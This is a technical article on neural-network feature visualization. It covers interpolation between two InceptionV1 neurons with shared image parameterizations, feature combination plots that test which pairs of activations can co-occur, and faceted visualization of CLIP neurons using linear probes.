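| 32 by 32 | 1 | the same in every frame |
| 16 by 16 | 1 | the same in every frame |
| 16 by 16 | 2 | blends from one version to the other |
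| 8 by 8 | 1 | the same in every frame |
| 8 by 8 | 2 | blends from one version to the other |

The code adds to these a separate 128 by 128 image for each frame, stored as Fourier coefficients. The shared grids hold about 18,000 adjustable numbers and the separate images about 300,000. The largest grid has one value for every two pixels in each direction, which is fine enough to draw much of a pattern. The two blended grids also contribute a component of the broad colours that changes evenly from the first frame to the last, regardless of the neurons.

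With this arrangement, the landmarks mostly stayed in place. Schubert pointed out a yellow swirl in the top left corner that turned into an eye across the series. He added that a rerun would give different details but similar alignment.

### How sharing brings the frames into line

Like the Fourier parameterization, sharing doesn't rule out any image. It changes only which solution a run is likely to reach. The optimizer could still leave the shared grids at zero and produce each frame independently. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a run ends at that solution. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, sharing enlarges the basins of the aligned solutions.

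They illustrate this with two variables, $x$ and $y$, that stand for two frames. Both have the same loss, which the optimizer minimizes:

$$L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$$

The loss is zero at $z = 1$ and at $z = -1$, so the pair has four equally good solutions. Two are aligned, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and two are unaligned, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. When random starts are independent and each variable descends separately, the signs agree only half the time.

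Separate descent starts at $(x, y) = (-0.1, 0.3)$ in this example. The negative gradient, $-L'(z) = 4z(1-z^2)$, is initially $-0.396$ for $x$ and $1.092$ for $y$. So $x$ decreases to $-1$ and $y$ increases to $1$, which leaves them unaligned.

Suppose $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, where $s$ is the shared part, and the run starts from the same point, with $u = -0.1$, $v = 0.3$ and $s = 0$. The push on $u$ is still $-0.396$ and the push on $v$ is still $1.092$. But $s$ affects both losses, so its push is their sum, $0.696$. The variable $x$ therefore rises at a rate of $-0.396 + 0.696 = 0.300$. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes $x$ from $-0.1$ to $-0.097$, whereas separate descent takes it to $-0.104$. On the thirteenth step $x$ becomes positive, when $y$ is about 0.62. The run ends at $(1, 1)$, with $u = v = 0.4$ and $s = 0.6$.

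The unaligned solutions still exist. From $(-0.9, 0.3)$, shared descent ends at $(-1, 1)$ because $x$ starts so close to its own solution that the pull from $y$ can't move it away. Sharing matters most at the beginning, when the variables are near zero and the sum $x + y$ grows at a rate of 12 while the difference $x - y$ grows at a rate of only 4. As a result, the variables usually have the same sign before their difference has grown much. An image that starts as faint noise is in a similar position.

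The same calculation works for a series of images. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the total objective with respect to frame $i$, measured before the sigmoid. If the shared part has full resolution, a plain gradient step changes frame $i$ by

$$\eta\Big(g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\Big)$$

A change that raises all six objectives equally moves seven times as fast as it would without sharing. A change that helps some frames and hurts others by the same amount gets no help from the shared part. Lucid's shared grids apply this advantage mainly to coarse structure, since a coarse grid can't carry fine detail. (With Adam the advantage is smaller than sevenfold.)

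The toy problem is easier than an interpolation in one respect, since its two variables have the same loss and aligning them doesn't raise it. The frames of an interpolation have different objectives, and where these favor different changes to the shared part, the larger gradients determine the result. Neuron 460 has the larger activations, so the shared layout may suit it better than neuron 476. Dividing each activation by its solo maximum would reduce that bias, as it does for a single joint image.

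### Adding an alignment term

The shared series still shifted a little from frame to frame. For a smoother animation, Schubert added a penalty on the differences between frames:

$$\sum_{i} J^{(i)}(x_i) \;-\; 0.1\,\big(D_{\text{mixed3b}} + D_{\text{mixed4a}}\big)$$

Each $D$ measures how much the activations of different frames differ at each position in the named layer. Lucent's documentation describes it as an L2 distance (based on squared differences) between neighbouring images. The penalty weakens as the frames get further apart in the series, and Schubert set the ratio that controls this to 5 instead of the default 2.

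Unlike sharing, the penalty changes the objective, so the optimization may favour a frame that resembles its neighbours over one that scores higher for its own weights. Schubert called the result mostly an aesthetic experiment for this reason. His choice of layers is also a problem. Neurons 476 and 460 are channels of mixed4a, so one of the two penalties directly discourages sudden changes in the activations that the series is supposed to reveal. Penalizing only mixed3b, an earlier layer, would interfere less.

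The 2017 series in *Feature Visualization* also used a small alignment objective, on lower layers, and so did the final animation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*. Sharing alone therefore does not explain their smoothness. Anyone making a new series to study the neurons can easily leave this objective out. According to Lucent's documentation, sharing works well by itself and the alignment function may be obsolete.

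### When changing the weights gives a gradual passage

Even perfect alignment would not guarantee frames that mix the two neurons. Whether the frames mix them depends on the outer edge of the achievable set, which contains the activation pairs that some image can produce. We write $a$ and $b$ for the two activations, each as a fraction of its solo maximum.

Suppose the edge is a quarter circle, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The best point for weights $(\alpha, \beta)$ is the one where a line of slope $-\alpha/\beta$ just touches the circle:

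$$a = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}}, \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}}$$

Weights of $(0.75, 0.25)$ put the best point at $(0.95, 0.32)$, and equal weights put it at $(0.71, 0.71)$. The point moves gradually along the circle as the weights change.

Now suppose the edge is a straight line, $a + b = 1$. Substituting $b = 1 - a$ turns the weighted sum into

$$\alpha a + \beta(1-a) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,a$$

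The best value of $a$ is 1 if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and 0 if it is smaller. At equal weights every point on the line ties, and any shift from equality makes the result jump to a pure image of one neuron. An inward-bending edge produces the same jump. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* warns against weighted sums for this reason when nobody knows the shape of the edge beforehand, as is usual with two neurons.

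The frames can also jump when the edge bulges slightly outward, so a jump does not prove that the edge is straight or dented. On the curve $a^{1.2} + b^{1.2} = 1$, for example, one blend brings both neurons to 56 per cent of their maxima, slightly better than the 50 per cent on the straight line. At the best point the ratio $a/b$ equals $(\alpha/\beta)^5$, so a modest imbalance in the weights becomes a very strong one in the image. The table gives the best point for each frame of a six-frame series.

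| Weights on A, B | Quarter circle | Shallow bulge | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.97, 0.24 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.83, 0.55 | 0.93, 0.12 | 1, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.55, 0.83 | 0.12, 0.93 | 0, 1 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.97 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

On the shallow bulge, the series appears to jump between the third and fourth frames, even though a gradual passage exists. Weights of $(0.52, 0.48)$ would give $(0.67, 0.45)$, but an evenly spaced series skips them. This problem is well known in other fields. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009), on planning paths under competing costs, notes that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced solutions. It also rejects estimating the solutions in a gap from those on either side, because the trade-off curve may be broken there.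 When a series appears to jump, it is sensible to add frames with weights close to the switch. A more direct approach is to choose the ratio of activations for each frame instead of the ratio of weights.

With raw activations, equal weights favour the neuron with the larger values. If neurons 476 and 460 were on a straight edge, the series would jump from 476 to 460 when the weight on 460 passed about 0.43, where $0.57 \times 1{,}281$ roughly equals $0.43 \times 1{,}673$. On a quarter circle, equal weights would bring 476 to 61 per cent of its maximum and 460 to 79 per cent.

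The discussion so far concerns the best image for each set of weights, but gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), on the design of mechanical structures, notes that a weighted sum can approximate the inward-bending parts, or dents, of a trade-off curve if the optimizer finds only local optima. The weighted sum has no peak inside a single smooth dent, so an ascent that starts there moves toward one end. But a large dent can consist of several small bulges, each from a different image layout, and a run can stop on any of them.

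Sharing part of the image across frames makes a middle frame more likely to settle on a local peak instead of jumping to a better image of one neuron. The end frames help to choose the layout of the shared part, and the middle frame may stay near that layout. The series would then change gradually, where optimizing each frame separately and thoroughly would have produced a jump. The intermediate images would have real activations, but they would not be the best images for their weights.

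### What the notebook's totals imply about neurons 476 and 460

Schubert's notebook gives only the total for each series, not the two activations in each frame. Some totals are still informative, and the trial in which all six frames were the same image is the most useful.

If that one image produces activations $J_{476}$ and $J_{460}$, the total is $3(J_{476} + J_{460})$, because the six weights on each neuron add up to 3. Any weights symmetric about the middle of the series would give the same factor. With a total of 6,464, the two activations sum to about 2,155, which is 73 per cent of the combined 2,954 that the neurons reached in separate images.

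Neuron 476 reached at least 482, or 38 per cent of its solo value, and neuron 460 reached at least 874, or 52 per cent, according to bounds like those for the earlier joint run. One image excited both neurons substantially, even though the optimizer worked with raw pixels, which usually gives lower scores than optimizing the Fourier coefficients used in the solo runs.

In the middle of the series, a blend of the two neurons was better than a jump from one to the other. Suppose that every frame in a jump showed only the neuron with the higher weighted score, and that the other neuron's activation was zero. The third and fourth frames would then score $0.6 \times 1{,}281 = 769$ and $0.6 \times 1{,}673 = 1{,}004$, or 1,772 together. If both frames showed the common image instead, their scores would add up to $J_{476} + J_{460}$, or 2,155, however the activations divide between the neurons. That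 is 22 per cent more.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each solo image produces zero activation in the other neuron. The solo image for neuron 476 may also excite neuron 460 to some degree, and vice versa. If those two activations add up to about 960 or more, the common image has no advantage. Measuring the other neuron's activation on each solo image would settle this.

The totals of the other series are less informative. The table compares them with the total for a hypothetical series that jumps, calculated from the solo values under the same assumption of zero. The partly shared run without an alignment term comes from the 2017 article's notebook, which uses an older version of Lucid to interpolate between the same two neurons.

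| Series | Frames | Steps | Total | Hypothetical jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frames | 5 | 512 | 5,701 | 6,005 |
| Separate frames | 5 | 1,024 | 6,234 | 6,005 |
| One image for all frames | 6 | 512 | 6,464 | 7,089 |
| Partly shared | 6 | 512 | 7,414 | 7,089 |
| Partly shared, with alignment term | 6 | 512 | 7,277 | 7,089 |

Apart from the single common image, every series has a total within about five per cent of the total for a jump. Solo runs on neuron 476 varied by about a tenth, so these totals can't show whether the frames passed gradually from one neuron to the other. They also don't show that sharing improves the score, because the series differ in number of frames, number of steps and parameterization, and each total comes from a single run. The total for the series with the alignment term fell from 7,277 after 512 steps to 6,642 after 1,024.

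A six-frame jump has a total of 7,089, or about 7,472 if the common image replaces its two middle frames. The partly shared series reached 7,414, as one would expect if its middle frames were blends, but confirming that would require the activations of each frame.

### Separating the network's contribution from the sharing

The continuity of objects from frame to frame in Schubert's series, including the yellow swirl that seems to turn into an eye, comes mainly from the shared grids. These put similar colours and shapes in the same corner of every frame, and the separate parts then adapted them to each frame's weights. In frames optimized separately, the same two neurons produced eyes in unrelated places. The swirl's apparent change into an eye therefore doesn't by itself show that the network represents swirls and eyes as related.

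The network still played some part in this. A round patch of colour could be the basis of both a swirl and an eye without a large loss of activation, which would not be true of every pair of features. The swirl is weak evidence of this compatibility. The single image that excited both neurons is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of an animation.

Sharing can't have caused the ovals in the art pattern, because Schubert saw them in the second frame of the separate series, before he introduced any common part. They could still be an accident of one run, or something that neuron 476 sometimes produces by itself. If ovals appeared repeatedly in separate runs with a quarter of the weight on 460, but rarely in runs on 476 alone, the added objective would be the likely cause.

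Gradual changes in broad colour are the least trustworthy, because blending the two grids necessarily produces them. Using only grids that are identical in every frame would remove this effect. The landmarks should still line up, and any remaining change in colour would come from the separate parts.

Comparing a shared series with several separate ones at the same weights shows how sharing affects the activations. Both kinds of series should use the same number of steps and no alignment term, and the maker should record $J_A$ and $J_B$ for every frame. If the two activations change gradually in both kinds, sharing has affected only the layout, and the gradual change reflects what the two neurons allow. If they change gradually with sharing but jump in the separate runs, the scores of the middle frames help explain why. If the shared frames score higher, the separate runs probably stopped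 at poor local maxima. If the separate frames score higher, intermediate images exist, but an image dominated by one neuron is better at those weights, and sharing has kept the series from reaching it.

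## Measuring which combinations of two features are possible

Two features may fail to appear together because photographs rarely contain both, or because the network computes them in a way that prevents any image from exciting both. Ordinary photographs can't show which reason applies. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the first with elephants and broccoli, which almost never share a photograph, though a person shown an elephant made of broccoli recognizes both at once. For the second, they invent a pair of features, with pointiness computed as $x$ and roundness as $-x$. Whenever one is positive the other is negative, so no image can excite both.

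In August 2024 they presented a poster at a computational neuroscience conference on a method for telling the two cases apart. The method picks a ratio of two activations, searches for an image that produces it, and repeats this for ratios in every direction.

### Fixing the ratio instead of the weights

Because a weighted sum can skip every ratio between two pure images, Hamblin and colleagues specify the ratio itself. Let $y = (y_A, y_B)$ hold the two activations, each divided by its solo maximum, and let the target be a direction of length 1:

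$$h = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

An angle of 0° means A alone, 90° means B alone, and 45° means both equally. Beyond 90°, at least one of the two activations should be negative.

The dot product $y\cdot h$ is just a weighted sum again. The cosine of the angle between $y$ and $h$ measures the ratio correctly but ignores strength, so an image with activations of (0.01, 0.01) would score perfectly at 45°. The objective combines the two:

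$$C(y,\theta;p) = \frac{(y\cdot h)^{p+1}}{(\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert)^{p}}$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between $y$ and $h$, then $y\cdot h = \lVert y\rVert\cos\varphi$, and the formula reduces to

$$C = \lVert y\rVert\,\cos^{p+1}\varphi$$

A larger $p$ penalizes a wrong ratio more heavily. Hamblin and colleagues set $p = 4$ throughout, which raises the cosine to the fifth power.

With a target of 45°, images with activations (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a dot product of 0.707 with $h$, so a plain sum would rank them equally. The first image is 45° off target, so its score is multiplied by $0.707^4 = 0.25$ and falls to 0.177. The second is exactly on target, so its score stays at 0.707.

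$C$ also changes the gradient. At (1, 0), the plain sum rises equally fast whether A or B increases. Under $C$, increasing B raises the score five times as fast as increasing A, so when a run has started to produce only A, the gradient still pushes it strongly toward B.

The objective can also find blends that a sum would reject. An equal blend $(s, s)$ scores $s\sqrt2$, and a pure image scores $(1/\sqrt2)^{p+1}$, so the blend wins when

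$$s > 2^{-(p+2)/2}$$

With $p = 0$, the plain sum, each neuron must exceed half its solo maximum, while with $p = 4$ it only needs to exceed an eighth.

$C$ still only encourages the target ratio, so the best image may miss it slightly. For example, if the two activations trade off along the straight line $y_A + y_B = 1$ and the target is 30°, the best point under $C$ is about (0.67, 0.33), at an angle of 26°. Maximizing a weighted sum with the same $h$ would give a pure image of A.

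*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) had already used an objective of the same form to map InceptionV1. It averaged similar activations from a million photographs and optimized an image for each average. The activations of a whole layer took the place of $y$, so activity in any unwanted neuron lowered the cosine. For Hamblin and colleagues, $y$ has just two entries, and the objective doesn't constrain the layer's other neurons. That suits a question about one pair of features, but the resulting image may contain a good deal besides them.

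### How to read a feature combination plot

Hamblin and colleagues first recorded InceptionV1's responses to a sample of ImageNet photographs. They then chose pairs of neurons whose responses had the highest correlation in their layer, the lowest, or the closest to zero. Next, they optimized each neuron alone to get its solo maximum. For every pair, they ran the search at 60 angles, spaced six degrees apart around the full circle, with five random starts at each angle, for a total of 300 runs per pair.

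The plot has one neuron's activation on each axis, scaled so that the tip of the axis is the solo maximum. It contains four things:

- **Points.** Each shows the activations of the best of the five images for one angle.
- **Images.** Every second optimized image appears just outside its point.
- **A grey cloud.** These are the activations that the ImageNet photographs produced, on the same scale.
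- **A red loop.** Its distance from the centre in each direction is the average score $C$ over the five starts.

The points lie in the space of activations, while the loop shows scores, so only the loop's direction and relative size are meaningful. The loop also averages the five runs, while the points show only the best one. A good point with a low loop therefore suggests that the combination is possible but that most runs missed it.

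The formula gives the score to expect at 45° for several kinds of pair. The activations below are invented and are expressed as fractions of the solo maxima.

| Relation between the features | Best activations at 45° | Score $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| Quarter circle | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Straight line | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Deep dent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Never both positive | 1, 0 | 0.18 |

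The last row matters when judging such a plot, because the loop does not shrink to the centre even if the two neurons can never fire together. A pure image still scores $\cos^5\theta$ or $\sin^5\theta$, whichever is larger, which is 0.84 at 15°, 0.49 at 30° and 0.18 at 45°. A loop that follows this curve is therefore not evidence of co-activation. Drawing the curve on the plot would make the comparison easy.

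### What the plots showed

The clearest case of exclusion came from conv2d2, InceptionV1's third convolutional layer. The two most anti-correlated neurons there respond to gratings (parallel stripes) in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely gave both neurons a positive activation, and optimized images hardly did either. The red loop collapsed only in the upper right quadrant, where both activations are positive.

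Other anti-correlated pairs showed no such collapse. Their features seldom occurred together in photographs, but optimization could still produce images with both. A strong negative correlation is therefore compatible with either explanation.

Two pairs with zero correlation also differed quite a bit from each other. In one, the activations traded off linearly near their limits, so raising one neuron's activation lowered the other's by a proportional amount. In the other, both neurons could come close to the maxima they reached alone at the same time. Correlation summarizes responses to ordinary photographs, most of which excite a neuron only weakly, while the plot shows the extremes, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree.

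A linear trade-off between features A and B can arise even if neither suppresses the other in the network. With a whole-channel objective, splitting the image between A and B is enough to produce one. At a single position, the limited range of pixel values has a similar effect because two overlaid patterns must share the available contrast. If the response is proportional to contrast, each pattern then has about half its usual strength. Hamblin and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged over the channel or used one position, so the trade-off in their linear pair could result from limited image space or contrast alone.

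The gratings need a different explanation, because overlaying them gives a plaid, which is a possible image. If the gratings only had to share contrast, each neuron would still respond at about half strength, so something must suppress one neuron's response when the other grating is present.

### Whether the network learned to keep the gratings apart

Hamblin and colleagues noticed that the collapsed quadrant is the only one in which both activations stay nonzero after the next step, the ReLU. They take this as a sign that training made the combination impossible because it would increase the network's error later in the network.

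The asymmetry rules out the simplest explanation, that one neuron computes the negative of the other, as in the pointy and rounded example. If it did, the two could never both be negative, and the lower left quadrant would collapse as well.

Mutual inhibition fits better. Suppose that an earlier layer supplies two values, $e_1$ and $e_2$, for the strength of each grating, neither of which can be negative. Each neuron adds its preferred grating and subtracts $k$ times the other:

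$$y_A = e_1 - k\,e_2, \qquad y_B = e_2 - k\,e_1$$

Both features can be positive only if $e_1 > k e_2$ and $e_2 > k e_1$, which together require $k < 1$. With $k = 2$, a single grating gives (1, −2) or (−2, 1), and a plaid gives (−1, −1). Every quadrant except the upper right is reachable, as in the plot. This circuit is invented, but it needs only negative weights that are large enough.

Three months before the poster, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) had argued in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that negative weights make features selective. About half the weights in a typical network are negative, and the ReLU gives inhibition a different role from excitation. The paper supported its theory with "virtual lesioning" experiments, which intervene on inhibitory connections inside the network rather than on the image.

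That work makes it plausible that the constraint is learned, since training set the weights. It also weakens the claim that the network learned the constraint because firing together would cause harm. A neuron that detects one orientation has to ignore the others, and strong inhibition does this. The two gratings could exclude each other as a by-product, even if their firing together would do no harm.

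Two features might also be placed in opposite directions because they rarely occur together in the training data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes very small networks that had to represent four features in two dimensions. When two features never occurred together in training, the networks tended to place them in opposite directions. Sharing an axis causes no interference if only one of the pair is ever present. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes practical use of this arrangement. A sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations using a learned dictionary of directions, normally needs two directions for such a pair, but the version in this paper needs only one, and the sign of its activation indicates which feature is present.

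Exactly opposite directions would again give $y_B = -y_A$, which does not match the open lower left quadrant. The toy result is better evidence for the general point that a network can learn to exclude a combination of features because it was absent from the training data, even if it would do no damage.

Two interventions would distinguish between these accounts. Removing the inhibitory weights that connect each grating to the opposite neuron and repeating the search would show whether inhibition prevents images from activating both neurons. To test whether joint activation is harmful, one could set both neurons directly to positive values and measure the classification error. Since any unusual activation may cause some error, this result should be compared with the error from equally large changes to a pair that can fire together. Hamblin and colleagues report neither test for the gratings.

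"Impossible" is also slightly too strong a word for this pair. Positive co-activation was rare in the photographs but did occur, so some images excite both neurons at least weakly. With $p = 4$, the objective scores a pure image higher than any equal blend below an eighth of the solo maxima, and optimized maxima can be far above the activations that photographs produce. A blend with activations typical of photographs could therefore exist and always score lower than a pure image. Raising $p$ to 8 would lower the threshold to one thirty-second.

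### How much a failed search proves

A single image that strongly excites both neurons shows that the two features can be combined, at least in the kind of image the search allowed. The results for compatible pairs are therefore firmer than the result for the gratings, which rests on a search failing to find such an image.

The search ran five times at each angle. If each run had a one in five chance of success, all five would still fail about a third of the time. The neighbouring angles add evidence, because 14 of the 60 targets lie inside the upper right quadrant, which makes 70 runs. But all 70 maximized the same kind of objective, so they could all miss an image that is hard to reach with that method.

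The restrictions on the image also matter. Hamblin and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues for their additional optimization techniques. If these included MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave, no run could put most of its contrast into two gratings. The solo runs would have been limited in the same way, so the effect on the ratio is hard to predict. Repeating the search with ordinary Fourier coefficients would show the effect.

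Actual proof requires a different kind of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, describes how much computation this takes. Once every ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a simple affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), which leaves a convex problem that a solver can settle. But if $U$ neurons could be either on or off for the allowed images, there may be $2^U$ on/off combinations to check. One position in conv2d2 takes its input from 576 neurons in the layer before. Better bounds can fix many of these neurons as on or off in advance, and each one fixed halves the worst-case number of combinations. This approach is most promising in early layers, because one position there depends on only a small patch of the image.

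Another limitation is that Hamblin and colleagues chose a few extreme pairs to plot, out of the 18,336 possible among conv2d2's 192 channels. These examples can show that different relations exist, but not how common each one is. The researchers describe them as perhaps only scratching the surface.

### A related experiment in monkeys

No one appears to have published a replication of the feature combination plots, and researchers still optimize images for plain sums of activations. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method for explaining a classifier's decision that includes optimizing an image for the summed activations of the neurons behind that decision. The resulting image may activate only some of those neurons.

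In the closest later work, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) asked which patterns of activity they could produce in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. They recorded from about ten sites while a monkey looked at photographs, then fitted an image network to the responses overnight. They used this model to make small changes to new photographs that would push the sites' activity in a chosen direction, and showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day.

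To handle the ratio, they maximized the change along the target direction and heavily penalized any change in other directions beyond a fixed limit, set between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations of a site's normal responses. They called the change achievable within this limit the direction's availability. Hamblin and colleagues instead multiplied by a power of the cosine.

Availability varied widely across directions, with the model predicting average changes of about 4 to 10 standard deviations. The measured changes were smaller, typically 2.7 standard deviations, but the order of the directions roughly matched the model's predictions. In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues chose the eight most available directions and the two least available, which makes agreement on the order easier. In the fourth, they sampled ten directions evenly from the ranking.

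In their experiments, the model found no effective change with a budget of zero, because the sites' responses were partly linked. Whether a combination counts as possible can therefore depend on how strictly one enforces the ratio. No single change worked when added to every photograph. Each photograph needed its own, which is a good reason to try many starting images before giving up on a difficult pair.

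### Repeating the measurement

The following procedure adds some checks to the original design.

1. **Choose what to measure.** Read both activations before the ReLU, so that they can be negative. Preferably measure them at a single position, and report the choice.
2. **Choose the pairs.** Compute correlations over several thousand photographs. Include uncorrelated and positively correlated pairs for comparison, and a few drawn at random.
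3. **Normalize.** Divide both activations by their solo maxima, as for a joint objective.
4. **Write the objective.** Use an even value of $p$. With an odd one the numerator is an even power, and an image exactly opposite to the target scores as well as one on target. Lucent again needs a minus sign in front.
5. **Protect the gradient.** At right angles to the target, $C$ is almost flat and a run can stall, which would look like an impossible pair. The notebook *Simple Activation Atlas*, written for Lucid, prevents this by never letting the cosine factor fall below 0.1. It also adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Its code averages the products in $y\cdot h$ instead of adding them, so for two neurons the "cosine" reaches at most 0.5. Replace the average with a sum.
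6. **Run the search.** Sixty angles with five starts each, at 512 steps, come to about 154,000 steps per pair. A first pass over the upper right quadrant alone needs about a quarter of that.
7. **Save both activations for every run.** Measure them on the finished image, without the random shifts. Plot all five results at each angle, together with the photographs and the curve for pure images.
8. **Search harder where the plot is empty.** Start from the two solo images overlaid (for gratings, a plaid) and from the photographs in which the weaker of the two neurons is strongest. Then try a higher $p$ and a different image parameterization.

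*Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) provides a library, Faccent, that extends Lucent to start from a photograph instead of noise. If a photograph already excites both gratings neurons a little, we can try to strengthen that response by optimizing the image while $C$ keeps the ratio near 45°. Success would show that the combination is possible, and repeated failure from such photographs would be considerably better evidence that it is impossible than failure from noise.

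## Steering a neuron's visualization toward faces, text or scenes

A second term in the objective can also help visualize a single neuron that has several facets, such as CLIP's spider neuron. Ordinary gradient ascent on such a neuron usually produces an image that either jumbles the facets together or shows only one. An image of only one facet looks clean but makes the neuron seem narrower than it is.

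Goh and colleagues suspect that the difference is related to mutual inhibition, and they point to the circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads in any pose. If the earlier detectors for two facets suppress each other, an image with both may excite the neuron less than an image with one, so gradient ascent produces only one. If they don't, adding the second facet raises the activation further, and the visualization combines both.

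In March 2021, Goh and colleagues introduced faceted feature visualization, in which the person making the image chooses which facet of a neuron to show. Researchers had already tried two other ways to visualize several facets of one neuron, and Gabriel Goh based the new method partly on the second.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues left the objective alone and changed the starting image. They worked with a close variant of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", the method has six steps:

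1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts items with similar numbers close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres.
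5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run the ascent ten times, starting each run from one of these averages.

A neuron inside the network has no corresponding class of photographs, so Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. They clustered these images by the activations of the neuron's layer.

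The ten pepper images included a single red pepper on white, several yellow ones, and green ones on a cutting board. For the "bow tie" neuron, one cluster produced cats wearing bow ties. Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200, probably because a large average is a grey blur that no longer shows any facet, while a single photograph is already a finished picture.

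It is less clear how much of the result comes from the neuron. The network labelled some of the finished "grocery store" images as custard apple or fig first and grocery store second. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method recovers what such photographs contain, since many pictures of grocery stores show rows of fruit. But the starting image, an average of 15 fruit displays, already contains fruit, and some of it may have survived the ascent. The user also chooses the number of facets, and k-means set to ten clusters returns ten whether the neuron has two facets or thirty.

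In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that this approach had limited success. A later method, *VITAL* (2025), also relies on real photographs but uses them throughout the run. It aligns the distribution of the image's features with that of reference photographs by sorting both sets of values and matching them rank by rank. This preserves detail that an average would blur, but gives the choice of reference photographs even more influence on the picture.

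### Rewarding differences between images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used no photographs. They optimized several images for the same neuron at once and added a term that rewards the images for differing from each other. To measure the difference they borrowed the Gram matrix from artistic style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For a layer with activations $a_{xyi}$, where $x$ and $y$ give the position and $i$ the channel, the matrix has the entries

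$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{xyi}\,a_{xyj}$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same places. The diversity term is minus the cosine similarity of these matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

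Here $\operatorname{vec}$ writes the matrix out as one long list.

The sum runs over all positions, so moving a pattern within the image doesn't change the matrix. Two images with the same eye in different corners therefore count as identical. This is desirable because new starting noise already produces new layouts. Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for dots. An image of stripes and an image of dots have a similarity of 0. If two images both contain stripes and dots, but one has them side by side and the other overlays them, their similarity is about 0.71, because only the overlay's matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries.

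Images generated with the diversity term suggested that unit 143 in mixed4a mainly responds to fur. An ordinary visualization of the unit showed eyes and downward curves, so one might have wrongly taken it for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads, but some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves. The photographs that activated the unit most were broadly consistent with a response to fur, and one of them showed a spoon with the colour and texture of fur.

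The diversity term rewards any difference between images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that this could add unrelated objects, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to many kinds of ball, ideally one image would show a football and another a golf ball, but the term does nothing to favor that division. Users also can't request a particular facet, such as only the face for a neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word.

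### Adding a probe to the objective

Goh and colleagues define a facet by a collection of images. They call the collection's subject, such as faces, text or indoor scenes, its theme. They train a linear probe on the collection to get one weight per activation, then use these weights in the objective.

Split the network at some layer below the neuron. Let $g(x)$ be the list of activations in that layer for image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation, from those activations up to the neuron's objective. The ordinary objective is then $f(g(x))$. Write $\nabla f$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to the activations in $g$, so that its entry $\partial f/\partial g_i$ is the rate at which the neuron's response rises with activation $i$. The faceted objective is

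$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In practice:

1. Collect images of the theme, and a second set of generic photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record $g$ for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from $g$ alone, and keep its weights $w$.
4. Start an image from noise and compute $g(x)$ and $f(g(x))$.
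5. Work backwards from the neuron to the split to get $\nabla f$.
6. Multiply $g$, $\nabla f$ and $w$ entry by entry, add up the results, and add the neuron's own objective.
7. Move the image a small step up the gradient of this total, and return to step 4 with the new image.

The probe needs training only once per theme. The same face weights work for every neuron above the split, which matters in a network with thousands of neurons. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) describes the layer that Goh and colleagues mainly studied, the last convolutional block of a CLIP model called RN50x4. For an image of 288 by 288 pixels, each of the layer's 2,560 channels has a 9 by 9 grid of positions, so $f$ for one channel would normally be the mean over 81 values.

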